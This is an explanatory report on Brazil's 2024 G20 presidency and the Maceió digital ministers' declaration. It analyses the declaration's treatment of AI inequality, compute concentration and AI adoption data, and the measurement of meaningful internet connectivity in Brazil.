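# Brazil's 2024 G20 presidency and the Maceió declaration on AI and inequality

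## The G20, Brazil's 2024 presidency and how the Maceió declaration was made

The Maceió declaration is a statement on digital policy that ministers of the Group of Twenty (G20) adopted on 13 September 2024 in Maceió, a city on Brazil's northeastern coast. It covers internet access, digital government, disinformation and artificial intelligence. The AI part is mostly about inequality. A few countries and companies build the technology, and the ministers wanted the rest to be able to build it, use it and gain from it. Brazil chaired the G20 that year, chose the subjects and led the drafting.

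### How the G20 works

The G20 brings together 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It started as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Heads of government joined in November 2008, when they met in Washington over the financial crisis, according to G20 Brasil's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page on the presidency's website. *What is the G20* (2025), a factsheet from South Africa's Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), says the forum has no secretariat, head office, charter or binding votes.

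The G20 has a presidency that passes to a new member each December for one year. The chair works with the previous chair and the next one (for Brazil, India and South Africa). G20 Rio, the host city's website for the summit, describes the chair as having "a certain capacity to set the group's agenda", which understates the chair's influence. In 2024 Brazil chose the themes, invited the international organisations that helped to write the background papers, and circulated the first draft on AI. Other members could object to Brazil's proposals, but they were responding to a text Brazil had written.

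Most of the negotiating happens well below the level of the leaders, in two tracks of meetings. Finance ministries run one, and the leaders' personal representatives, or "sherpas", run the other, which had 15 working groups in 2024. Officials in one of these, the digital economy working group, prepare the digital ministers' declaration.

Everything these groups produce needs consensus. According to the Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato's coverage of the leaders' summit in Rio, every member must consent to every recommendation, and points of disagreement drop out of the text. The least willing member therefore limits how strong each sentence can be. Drafters also use qualifiers that let everyone sign. The most common one in the Maceió text is "applicable legal frameworks", which means that nothing in the paragraph overrides a government's own law. In its review of South Africa's presidency,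 the year after Brazil's, the IEJ (2026) describes the result as a trade-off between ambition and agreement.

The consensus rule also makes omissions hard to interpret, because the finished text doesn't show whether a member struck a topic out or nobody proposed it.

### Brazil's agenda

Brazil took the chair on 1 December 2023. The Brazilian government's *Factsheet sobre a presidência brasileira do G20* lists its three priorities for the whole G20: social inclusion and the fight against hunger and poverty; energy transitions and sustainable development; and reform of the institutions of global governance. The programme had 134 meetings, 24 of them at ministerial level, across 15 Brazilian cities.

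Digital policy was a fairly recent addition to the G20's work. G20 Brasil's *DEWG*, the presidency's history of the working group, traces it to a single paragraph in the leaders' declaration of 2015. China set up a task force in 2016, Germany hosted the first meeting of digital ministers in 2017, and Italy turned the task force into a permanent working group in 2021. For 2024 Brazil gave the group four themes:

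- digital inclusion and universal, meaningful connectivity;
- digital government and the public infrastructure it needs, such as digital identity;
- the integrity of information online, and trust in the digital economy;
- artificial intelligence for sustainable development and the reduction of inequalities.

The link to the first overall priority was deliberate. The Brazilian government's *Outcomes of G20 Brazil 2024* (2024), a report to the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union (ITU), presents digital inclusion as one dimension of social inclusion. AI came under the same heading.

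Brazil settled on its topics early. The G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023) records that digital ministers meeting in Bengaluru in August 2023 welcomed Brazil's plans to work on connectivity, AI, information integrity and digital government. The AI topic was then just "artificial intelligence". The words about development and inequality came later, so Brazil still had room to choose the focus of its AI theme.

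### From Brasília to Maceió

Ambassador Luciano Mazza, who headed the foreign ministry's department for science, technology and intellectual property, coordinated the working group. Other parts of the government led on individual themes. Renata Mielli, special adviser at the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation, spoke for Brazil on AI. João Brant, secretary for digital policy in the president's communications office, handled disinformation. Three international organisations served as "knowledge partners", supplying research and draft documents: the ITU, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture).

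On 17 April 2024 the science ministry held a public seminar on AI in Brasília, with support from UNESCO, the foreign ministry, Brazil's data protection authority and several of the G20's official side groups for business, think tanks and civil society. Government delegates began a three-day meeting in the same city the next morning. The G20 working group's report on the seminar, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Social Equity and Sustainable Development*, sets out the argument about unequal access to AI that Brazil went on to make in the negotiations.

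At the third meeting, held in São Luís from 11 to 13 June, Mielli shared an initial draft on AI with the other members, according to G20 Brasil's *G20 Radio Bulletin 111* (2024). Mazza said in the same bulletin that other countries were generally receptive to Brazil's proposals.

Four side groups, for civil society, labour, think tanks and women, wrote the "São Luís Declaration" on AI as a joint appeal to the G20. The city's name has caused some confusion since, because the declaration is not a government text. The groups launched it on 10 September, according to T20 Brasil's *São Luís Declaration* (2024), when officials were already in Maceió finishing the ministerial text. They had been making their case to delegates for months, but the finished appeal can hardly have changed the ministerial text much.

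The last round of talks among officials ran from 9 to 11 September. On the first day Mazza said that the main framework was almost complete, but acknowledged differing perspectives, "especially in the details of the text", as G20 Brasil's *Brasil bets on digital inclusion to reduce inequalities* (2024) paraphrased it. The working group had consensus on all four themes by the evening of 11 September, according to G20 Brasil's *For the first time, the fight against disinformation will be part of...* (2024). Two days later the ministers approved the text that the officials had negotiated. The published version shows signs of the rush, as the page that introduces the annexes still calls them annexes to the "Draft Ministerial Declaration".

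Bruna Santos, who took part in the civil society group, writes in *G20 Brazil Summit* that diverging national interests, unequal levels of technology, and worries about disinformation and AI often complicated the negotiations. She does not say which governments objected to what.

### The first full consensus since 2021

*Líderes do G20 reforçam papel da inclusão digital e IA*, an article from Brazil's state-owned IT company Serpro, quotes a Serpro manager as saying that Brazil's presidency was the first in three years to reach consensus. This is correct for the digital ministers' declaration as a whole, since the ministers adopted one in Italy in 2021 and did not adopt another until Maceió.

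In 2022, under Indonesia's presidency, the chairing minister wrote to his colleagues that "no consensus was reached" on a declaration, and he issued a summary in his own name (G20, *Minister's Letter and Chair's Summary*, 2022). In 2023, under India's presidency, the members agreed on an "outcome document" except for a paragraph on the war in Ukraine. Russia rejected that paragraph, and China said the meeting was the wrong place for geopolitics.

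The war, not digital policy, blocked a declaration in both years. The Indonesian chair reported broad consensus on all the substantive issues, and Russia accepted the rest of the Indian text.

Brazil avoided the problem by leaving the war out of the document. In July 2024 it reached an understanding with the other members that allowed ministers to adopt consensus texts again, according to the Brazilian government, and 12 of the 15 working groups then issued ministerial declarations. The Maceió declaration mentions neither Ukraine nor Gaza. A separate page, the G20's chair's statement (2024), records that some members wanted to discuss those conflicts, that others thought the G20 was the wrong forum, and that Brazil would raise the matter with the sherpas.

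That was a diplomatic success, but the 2025 meeting in South Africa ended in a chair's statement again, according to the list of meetings in the G20 Research Group's *Ministers Responsible for the Digital Economy*. We can learn little from this success about how hard the members found it to agree on AI, because they had been agreeing on digital policy all along.

### What the ministers adopted

The G20's Maceió declaration (2024) has 27 numbered paragraphs and four annexes. The first three paragraphs are introductory, and the next twenty follow Brazil's four themes, each of which has its own annex. The last four thank the partners, hand over to South Africa and renew the working group's terms of reference.

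| Theme | Paragraphs | Annex | Knowledge partner | Brazilian lead or spokesperson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 4–7 | 1: guidelines on indicators for measuring it | ITU | Daniel Cavalcanti, communications ministry |
| Digital government | 8–11 | 2: principles for governing digital identity | OECD | Luana Roncaratti, public services ministry |
| Information integrity | 12–16 | 3: examples of policies | UNESCO | João Brant, president's communications office |
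| Artificial intelligence | 17–23 | 4: resources that countries need for AI | UNESCO | Renata Mielli, science ministry |

The section on AI is the longest, at seven paragraphs. In *Transformação Digital Inclusiva*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2024), who worked on the think tanks' contribution, also had the impression that AI stood out among the four priorities.

The Maceió declaration is not law, so a government that ignores it breaks no treaty and faces no court. The German Federal Ministry of Finance writes in *G20 Finance Track Documents* that G20 decisions "may not be legally binding" but carry strong political influence and can prompt reforms at home. The declaration's main text does not commit anyone to paying a specific sum. Its two dated targets, halving the digital gender gap and providing legal identity for all, are both set for 2030 and come from earlier agreements. The closest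 the text comes to a decision with immediate effect is in the last paragraph, where the ministers "hereby renew" the mandate of their own working group.

The declaration is non-binding, but its verbs still show how far each government was willing to go. The ministers use the strongest verb, "commit", for AI policies that are "risk-based and human-centric, development-oriented, innovation-friendly", a list that offers something to every member. They use a weaker verb, "welcome", for the annexes on connectivity, digital identity and AI. The weakest wording only records that something happened. For example, UNESCO helped Brazil produce a toolkit that countries can use to assess their readiness for AI, and the ministers wrote only that the Brazilian presidency "presented" it.

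The annexes differ in the same way. Members and invited countries jointly endorsed the principles on digital identity. The connectivity guidelines are voluntary, according to their text. The recommendations in the AI annex, annex 4, are Brazil's. "The Brazilian G20 presidency outlined" them, and the other governments welcomed the document that contains them. Quoting annex 4 as what the G20 has agreed to do about AI therefore overstates its status.

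G20 declarations get their political influence mainly from repetition. Once every member has accepted a phrase, the next presidency can reuse it without a dispute, and a government that wants to drop it has to explain why. The AI section of the Maceió declaration depends heavily on such repetition.

### What the G20 had already said about AI

Paragraph 17, which opens the AI section, "reaffirms" two older texts and builds on another. Of the G20's own texts, the oldest is the set of AI principles that trade and digital ministers endorsed in Tsukuba, Japan, in June 2019. (The working group's official page, G20 Brasil's *Digital Economy*, seems to place them a year earlier, under Argentina, but the presidency's longer history has the right date.) The ministers drew them from a recommendation that the OECD had adopted the month before. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI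 principles* lists the five:

1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
2. human-centred values and fairness;
3. transparency and explainability;
4. robustness, security and safety;
5. accountability.

The principles are explicitly non-binding. In the accompanying statement, the G20 ministers also named six problems: changes in the labour market, privacy, security, ethical issues, new digital divides and the need for AI capacity building. Digital divides and capacity building became the core of Brazil's AI agenda five years later. Safety was already part of the fourth principle, which the Maceió declaration reaffirms along with the others.

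The other G20 text is the declaration that the leaders adopted in New Delhi in September 2023. The ministers at Maceió took from it a commitment to "leverage AI for good and for all", unlock its full potential, share its benefits and "mitigate its risks". Every government can support mitigating risks when the risks aren't specified. Paragraph 17 also reaffirms UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and paragraph 18 acknowledges two UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024, one on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and one on capacity building.

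On 1 November 2023, a month before it took the G20 chair, Brazil joined 27 other countries and the European Union in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models. The AI paragraphs of the Maceió declaration, which the G20 agreed under Brazil's leadership ten months later, mention neither the Bletchley Declaration nor that danger.

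## Inequality: what Brazil said was wrong with the way AI is developing

Brazil's main complaint about AI was that a few countries and companies controlled it. The South African Press Council's *G20 Ministerial Declaration on trust and connection in the digital economy* (2024) reproduces the presidency's outline of its four digital themes. Brazil argued there that debates about AI focused mostly on generative models and responsible use, and were "not deep enough" on the concentration of "capacities, datasets and infrastructure in a few actors". It also objected that this concentration did not reflect the world's languages, cultures, races and regions.

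The Brazilian texts use "inequality" and "divide" for at least four different problems:

- unequal access to AI tools, which depends on having a connection, a device and some skills;
- unequal ability to build AI, which takes data, researchers, money and compute (the computing power that trains and runs models);
- unequal presence in training data, so that models work better in some languages and for some people than for others;
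- unequal economic gains, meaning who ends up with the profits, wages and savings.

The remedy depends on which kind of inequality a government has in mind. Cheaper internet access helps people use AI but doesn't give a country the chips to train a model. A company can sell a model that works well in Yoruba and still keep all the profits in California.

### What the ministers agreed about each kind

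Paragraph 20 is the declaration's main statement on the AI divide. It is easy to miss because the UK government's web copy omits it and the Press Council's copy has only a note that there was "no point 20 in the document". The G20 text on the website of Japan's communications ministry is complete.

| Kind of inequality | Paragraphs | What the ministers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI tools | 19 | To promote "equitable access to and sharing of" AI's benefits |
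| Ability to build AI | 20, 21 | To recognise the gap, and to call for voluntary cooperation on skills, research, data and compute |
| Presence in training data | 20 | That AI systems "should seek to reflect" diverse contexts, using representative datasets |
| Economic gains | 17, 19, 20 | That everyone should share the benefits, and that AI can be a tool against poverty |

The ministers give the most attention to the ability to build AI. In paragraph 21, they say they want developing countries to take part in "the development, deployment and use" of AI, and they name some of what this requires. The only sentence on training data is weak, because a developer can "seek to reflect" the world's diversity without succeeding.

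The other two kinds get much less attention. Paragraph 19 is about access to AI's benefits, a looser idea than access to the tools, and the declaration covers the practical obstacles to getting online under a different theme. On economic gains, the ministers repeat that benefits are for all but don't say how people would share them. The AI paragraphs contain nothing about wages, jobs, profits or tax, although the G20 had named changes in the labour market as a problem in 2019.

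Paragraphs 20 and 21 also differ in how sure the ministers are. The ministers treat existing disparities within countries, and between developed and developing ones, as a fact, but describe AI making them worse as only a "potential risk".

### The Brasília seminar

Brazil had made the case at greater length at its April seminar. The G20 page for the event gives its subject as the "uneven global distribution of AI assets and infrastructure". The programme listed speakers from OpenAI and Google on the panels about ethics and governance, but neither company had a speaker on the infrastructure panel, where the criticism of large technology firms was most direct.

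The G20's official summary attributes few of its points to named speakers, and governments did not negotiate it. Its best-known figure is that 80% of data centres are in developed countries, with an even wider gap in high-performance computing. The summary gives no source for the 80% figure, which also counts buildings rather than computing power, and one site can hold hundreds of times as many chips as another.

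The argument also concerns dependence. If a few firms in rich countries own the infrastructure, developing countries risk "becoming mere data exporters to the Global North". Like countries that export raw materials and buy back finished goods, people in the Global South would generate data that companies elsewhere turn into products, then pay to use those products. According to the G20's news report, Fernanda Martins of InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, said on the infrastructure panel that data from the majority of the world's population was being extracted for the benefit of a minority.

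The seminar's answer to dependence was "digital sovereignty", a country's power to decide the important questions about its own digital infrastructure and AI. According to the summary, states control their territory, but technology companies may decide what happens in their "digital territories". The summary recommends that developing countries train specialists, set rules for data, invest in compute and regulate platforms.

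Sovereignty is a different goal from equality, and the two can conflict. A government could gain more control by insisting on a domestic AI system, but leave its citizens worse off if that system is inferior to the foreign one and more expensive. The summary also says AI development should protect the sovereignty of Indigenous peoples and other minorities. But a state that wins control of data from a foreign company does not necessarily give these groups any of that control.

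### "Super intelligent" AI and AI for real needs

The summary contrasts the AI "we envision", which may be futuristic, "super intelligent" and expensive, with AI that meets real needs in medicine, farming, disaster management and the reduction of greenhouse gas emissions.

Tatiane Nogueira, a machine learning researcher at the Federal University of Bahia, said that the AI people want is the futuristic kind, for a "highly connected and super intelligent 5.0 society", when what they need is "AI that helps us". She seems to have been talking about priorities rather than superintelligence, the idea of AI that far exceeds human ability. She used "super intelligent" to describe the society, but the summary applies it to the AI. Her remark is not evidence that the seminar considered superintelligence and dismissed it.

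It has good support as advice on priorities. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing economies adapt cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs rather than build frontier models, the most capable of the day.

But the two kinds of AI are less distinct than Nogueira suggested, because the expensive general-purpose models are also useful for practical things. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) cites studies that tested AI models on Japanese professional exams, including the medical licensing exam. Accuracy rose from about 51% with earlier models to over 90% with recent ones. The best tool for a clinic that wants help with medical questions may therefore be a product of the race Nogueira was criticising.

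### What happened to corporate power

The seminar's summary is as concerned with companies as with countries. It describes AI development as "concentrated in a small group of private companies" and connects this with power imbalances between countries, new social inequalities and harm to democracy. It also mentions a "heavy dependency on Big Tech companies" and, in one place, suggests fostering competition.

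Almost none of this reached the ministers' AI paragraphs, which do not mention concentration, dependence, market power or sovereignty. They mention the private sector once, in paragraph 23, as one of the stakeholders that need better "capabilities and tools". That paragraph describes the seminar itself, but it replaces the "uneven global distribution of AI assets and infrastructure" with "prevailing disparities in terms of conditions, possibilities and capacities". The new wording removes the reference to assets, and with it the question of whether their owners should have so many of them.

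Annex 4 touches on sovereignty, but only in Brazil's own recommendation to improve countries' capacity "to determine their own digital and AI future". The ministers took the opposite position on data exports. Paragraph 10, in the section on digital government, reaffirms the importance of "enabling cross-border data flows", subject to domestic and international law.

The G20 was willing to criticise technology companies. In paragraph 12 the ministers call for "transparency and responsibility" from digital platforms and partly blame economic incentives for the spread of disinformation. Governments find it easier to agree on complaints like these, about how companies behave, than on complaints about how much companies own.

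One plausible explanation is that the United States, home to most of the companies, would not have accepted stronger language. But Brazil may also not have pressed the point. Corporate concentration is missing too from the list of policy implications at the end of the seminar summary, which no other government had negotiated. That list recommends investment, education and public-private partnerships, so companies appear in it mainly as partners.

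Rich members could support the version that survived without much difficulty, since more use of AI in the Global South means more customers for the companies that already sell it. Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, backed Brazil's plan to promote the *use* of AI there "to guarantee equal opportunities worldwide", according to heise online's *G20 countries want to guarantee equal opportunities in and with AI worldwide*.

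### Where the computing power is

Brazil's case rests on three premises: that AI resources are concentrated, that this concentration produces unequal benefits, and that international cooperation can correct it.

The first claim is true, and more so than the seminar's 80% figure suggests. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for everyone else. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

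Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data do not cover every owner, but any error is unlikely to be large enough to change this conclusion.

These numbers do not fit the North–South framing very well. Epoch AI found in May 2025 that Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in supercomputing, had marginal shares of the world's AI clusters. China, which counts itself a developing country, came second with 15%. The 15% is a share of large clusters, so it can't be compared directly with the 10% above. The main divide in building AI is between the United States and everyone else, with China a distant second. Most of the rich governments that signed the Maceió declaration were on the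 same side of that divide as Brazil.

### Who uses AI

The second premise is weaker, at least for access. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product in a given period. The G20's member countries looked like this in the first quarter of 2026:

| Country | Share using AI | Country | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 47.8% | Japan | 22.5% |
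| United Kingdom | 42.2% | Argentina | 21.9% |
| Australia | 39.5% | Mexico | 20.1% |
| Canada | 37.3% | Brazil | 19.1% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | India | 17.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | Turkey | 17.4% |
| Germany | 31.1% | China | 16.4% |
| Italy | 30.2% | Indonesia | 14.1% |
| Saudi Arabia | 29.4% | Russia | 9.5% |
| South Africa | 23.1% | | |

The United States and China have the most compute, but the United States ranks 21st in the world in AI use, and China ranks below Brazil. The United Arab Emirates leads with 70.1%. The main reason is cloud computing, which lets a person in Paris send a question to a server in Virginia and get the answer in seconds. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) includes the caveat that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

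The gap in AI use between North and South is still large. In early 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used AI, against 15.4% in the Global South. Microsoft attributes this to differences in electricity, internet access and digital skills. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing AI users by internet users gives roughly 31% in the North and 23% in the South, so internet access seems to explain part of the gap but leaves much of it unexplained.

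Language also contributes to unequal use of AI. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less even after adjustment for income and internet access, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. In South Korea and Japan, use rose quickly as models improved in Korean and Japanese. Much of that improvement came from American models, so AI can improve in a country's language without the country building anything. This may not happen for languages with few speakers and little money behind them, since companies have much less reason to work on them.

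Microsoft describes the North–South gap in AI use as widening, and in percentage points it is. The gap grew from 9.8 points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 points a year later, when use was 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's latest figures. Proportionally, the gap barely changed. People in the North were 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI at the start of that year and 1.78 times as likely at the end. Use in the South is growing at nearly the same rate as in the North, but from a lower base, so the South is not catching up.

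All these numbers are rough. Microsoft derives them from data that its own products send back, so they are probably least reliable where people mostly use other companies' software. It also corrects them for internet penetration, so some of the link between internet access and AI use comes from the method itself. The figures for the poorest countries can hardly be called national, because twelve West African countries, including Nigeria and Mali, have exactly the same share, 10.1%.

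They also say little about inequality *within* countries, which the ministers mention in paragraphs 20 and 21. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* breaks AI use down by state and county and finds large differences within the United States, which leads in building AI.

The second premise looks stronger for economic gains. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading AI firms in China, the runner-up to the United States, together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. The revenue from selling AI goes overwhelmingly to the places that build it. Revenue is only part of the gain, since a Brazilian accountant who finishes work in half the time also benefits, and nobody has a good international measure of such benefits. But the evidence supports Brazil's worry better if it is about profits than if it is about access.

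### What cooperation could change

Whether cooperation can correct the inequality depends on the kind. It has a good chance of correcting unequal access, because governments and development banks have spent decades extending power lines, networks and schooling, which Microsoft and the World Bank identify as missing. Training data is also a reasonable target, because collecting text and speech in a neglected language costs very little compared with a data centre.

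Building the largest models is much harder. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. A country with 1% of that compute would have the equivalent of about 171,000 H100s. If growth continued at the same pace, it would need more than 560,000 a year later to keep its 1% share. No voluntary programme of joint research and knowledge sharing operates on anything like that scale.

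Government policy affects who gets chips, but much of it isn't cooperative. The United States restricts exports of advanced chip technology to China, and Epoch AI expects these controls to hold back Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, through 2030. Both governments agreed at Maceió to call for "inclusive international cooperation" on AI.

Some countries have decided to buy their own compute. Nvidia calls projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest "sovereign AI", and these made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. According to Epoch AI, most of these projects appear to belong to companies rather than states. They may put the machines under local law, but they fall short of the control that speakers in Brasília had in mind.

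### A country of users that cannot build

Most people in a country could use AI even if nobody there could train a large model. Norway is close to this. Nearly half of its working-age people use AI, while the United States and China account for almost all the computing used to train frontier models, as a chart by Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's data shows. Among developing countries, Brazil is heading the same way. *Brasil supera EUA, Japão e Índia no uso avançado de inteligência artificial* (Neves, 2026) reports from a Microsoft study that fewer than one in five working-age Brazilians use AI, but 27% of those who do apply it to complex tasks, against an average of 16% across ten countries.

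Such a country does well on equitable access to AI's benefits, the standard in paragraph 19, but falls short of the standard in paragraph 21 because its people use AI and hardly take part in developing it. The ministers did not say which standard takes priority, which probably made the text easier to sign.

The sovereignty argument is strongest where a country depends on a few suppliers for AI. If schools, hospitals and ministries all run on models from two or three foreign companies, those companies can raise prices, withdraw a service or change a model's output on political questions, and the country has little to bargain with. This applies to Norway as much as to Brazil. An economist might object that most countries are better off importing aircraft and medicines they can't make, but AI differs in how much a country comes to depend on a few suppliers.

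The country needs to be able to switch suppliers, but it does not necessarily need a frontier model of its own. Open models, which anyone can download and run, make switching much easier. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). A country with some compute and enough skilled engineers could run such a model, adapt it to local languages and use it as a fallback if a foreign supplier became unreasonable. At the Brasília seminar, Luis Aranda of the OECD said that a national plan for compute has to include the skills and policies to use it well.

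Being able to switch would do less about profits, because the country would pay lower prices but most of the income from selling AI would still go abroad. If AI comes to do a large share of the world's paid work, where that income goes could matter more than anything else in this argument, and the declaration offers only the hope that benefits will reach everyone. But for countries where perhaps one person in ten uses AI, the lack of electricity and usable internet connections is probably more urgent.

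## Meaningful connectivity: what it is and how it is measured

In the connectivity section of the Maceió declaration, the ministers affirm their commitment to "universal and meaningful connectivity". "Universal" means that it covers everyone, and "meaningful" refers to its quality. In paragraph 4, the G20 describes a meaningful connection as one that allows a "safe, satisfying, enriching and productive online experience at an affordable cost". According to Annex 1, this requires a fast, reliable, affordable and secure connection that is always available, a suitable device, and enough skill to use both.

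### Coverage, use and quality

Statistics on internet access usually measure coverage, the share of people who live within range of a network, or use, the share who go online. Both are simpler than meaningful connectivity. The ITU counts as a user anyone who has been online even once in the past three months, a definition that dates from when few people had access, according to a 2024 study by CGI.br, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee.

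Annex 1 says that infrastructure allows 95% of the world's population to get online, yet paragraph 4 says that a third of the world is not connected. The offline share in 2024 was probably a little lower. The ITU later revised its estimate to 2.3 billion people offline, and *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains* (Odendaal, 2026) reports that 71% of people were online that year, which leaves 29% offline. Either way, most people who are offline could get a signal. The ministers say they remain offline because of cost, accessibility and a lack of digital skills.

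In its latest estimate, from November 2026, the ITU (2026) put the number of people using the internet at 6.3 billion, or 76% of the world, and the number offline at 2 billion. About 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network. Since only 3% are out of range and 24% are offline, at least seven in every eight people offline live where there is a signal, and more phone masts alone would do little for most of them.

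3G is an old and slow standard, though, and the gap between rich and poor countries is much wider for better service:

| Measure, 2026 | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People within reach of 5G | 86% | 4% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% |
| Monthly data per mobile broadband subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

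Price explains some of this. A common target is for basic mobile data to cost no more than 2% of average national income per person. The median price worldwide is 1.2%, but in the least developed countries it is 6.1%.

### The six dimensions in annex 1

The guidelines in annex 1 divide meaningful connectivity into six dimensions, with a list of possible indicators for each.

| Dimension | What it covers | One of the indicators |
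|---|---|---|
| Connection quality | Speed, reliability and stability | Households with broadband, by technology and speed |
| Availability for use | How often and where people go online | Frequency of internet use |
| Affordability | Cost relative to income | Price of a mobile data plan |
| Devices | Whether people have suitable equipment | Ownership of a smartphone |
| Digital skills | Competence and confidence online | Information and data literacy |
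| Security | Safe connections and safe use | Adoption of security measures |

National averages can hide large differences, so the guidelines recommend breaking down the results. The priority categories include age, gender, education, household income, and whether people live in a town or the countryside. Ethnicity, disability and migration status are among the optional ones. Countries may use data from telecoms operators instead of household surveys to measure connection quality, but according to a footnote, such data rarely allow these breakdowns. A government that chooses this cheaper option may therefore not find out who has slow connections.

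The guidelines are voluntary, and the list of indicators is "non-binding and non-exhaustive". They also set no thresholds, so a government that finds broadband in only 30% of its rural households and publishes the number has fully followed the guidelines.

In 2022, the ITU proposed targets for 2030, which CGI.br's study sets out in Portuguese. Every fixed broadband subscription should be faster than 10 megabits per second (Mbps), an entry-level subscription should cost at most 2% of average income, and 70% of people aged 15 and over should have basic digital skills. The ITU deliberately chose the same targets for every country. The G20 members, who include some of the richest countries in the world and some much poorer ones, agreed on what to measure but did not set thresholds.

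Brazil had asked whether members could agree on "comparable indicators and metrics", and the Brazilian government later reported a consensus on how to measure meaningful connectivity. That somewhat overstates the agreement, because two countries can pick different indicators from the list, collect the data in different ways and both say that they follow it. The guidelines are good enough to support a more modest claim by Daniel Cavalcanti of the communications ministry, reported by G20 Brasil, that the indicators would help each country make policy for the areas where it has problems.

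The first dimension includes reliability, but none of the listed indicators measures outages, including those that governments order. When the ITU drew up its own framework, members of its working group suggested counting deliberate shutdowns. The ITU refused on the grounds that shutdowns are political decisions and including them would be controversial.

The ministers agreed on even less about financing. Brazil had asked which kinds could speed up progress by 2030. In paragraph 7, the ministers say that financing from all sources "can play a critical role" and acknowledge the value of a seminar held on a Digital Infrastructure Investment Initiative. The Brazilian government says it mobilised G20 members in support of the initiative, which goes further than the text the ministers signed.

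### Two households that are both online

Brazil's own measure does have thresholds. Cetic.br, the research centre that produces the country's internet statistics, designed it for the CGI.br study, which came out in April 2024, five months before the Maceió meeting. It consists of nine yes-or-no tests, some about the person and others about the home, each worth one point, so each person scores from 0 to 9.

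Take two invented households, each with three people aged 10 or over. Both have fibre broadband, and the mother in each goes online every day, so official statistics would count both households as online. The first has an income of R$10,000 a month and pays R$120 for its connection. The second has R$2,000 and pays R$80. The mothers score as follows:

| Test | First mother | Second mother |
|---|---|---|
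| Home connection costs less than 2% of household income | 1 (1.2%) | 0 (4%) |
| Post-paid mobile plan | 1 | 0 (prepaid) |
| More than one device per person aged 10 or over | 1 (three phones, two laptops) | 0 (three phones) |
| Computer in the home | 1 | 0 |
| Uses both a phone and a computer | 1 | 0 |
| Fibre or cable connection at home | 1 | 1 |
| Home connection faster than 10 Mbps | 1 | 1 |
| Online every day or almost every day | 1 | 1 |
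| Goes online at home and at work, school or an access centre | 1 | 0 (home only) |
| **Score** | **9** | **3** |

The example also shows a weakness in the score. If the second family gets a laptop and the mother uses it, she gains three points, because the home now has four devices for three people, one of them is a computer, and she uses a second kind of device. Cutting the family's internet bill by more than half would gain her only one point. Someone who uses only a phone, in a home with no computer and one phone each, can't score more than 6. Barbosa and Castello (2025), in *Para além do acesso à Internet*, count people as meaningfully connected if they score at least 7.

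Whether a phone is enough for meaningful connectivity depends on what people need the internet for. Filling in a long form or writing an essay is hard on a phone, but messages, payments and most video work fine. How a measure treats phone-only access matters a great deal in Brazil, where 65% of internet users go online only by phone, according to Cetic.br's *TIC Domicílios 2025* (2025).

The score also covers only four of the six dimensions in annex 1. Cetic.br left out skills and security because it wanted to look first at the barriers to access, and skills also depend on factors such as age and culture. The second mother would still score 3 even if she were much better than the first at spotting a scam.

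### How well connected Brazilians are

The data come from TIC Domicílios, a survey that Cetic.br has run every year since 2005 with interviews in people's homes. The 2025 round covered 27,177 households and 24,535 people aged 10 and over.

In 2023, 84% of Brazilians were internet users, but only 22% scored 7 or more, and 33% scored 2 or less. This was a big improvement on 2017, when 10% were in the top group and 48% in the bottom one. But the top group has since stopped growing. It was 22% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, though the latest fall may be only sampling error. Between 2023 and 2025, the bottom group shrank to 30%, while the group with 3 or 4 points grew from 25% to 29%, so the recent progress has mostly been from very poor connectivity to poor connectivity.

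A lack of computers may be part of the reason. Telecompaper's *Internet reaches 95% of Brazil population in 2025* cites figures from IBGE, the national statistics office, showing that the share of Brazilian households with a computer has been falling and reached 38.7% in 2025. Cetic.br puts it at 32%. The two surveys also differ on the share of households with internet access, which is 95% in IBGE's and 86% in Cetic.br's. Comparisons between countries need a lot of caution when two respected surveys of the same country in the same year can differ this much on such a basic measure.

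Barbosa and Castello report that in 2023, 83% of people in class A, the richest group, were meaningfully connected, compared with 1% in classes D and E, the poorest. The share was 31% in the Southeast and 10% in the Northeast, and 25% in urban areas compared with 7% in rural ones.

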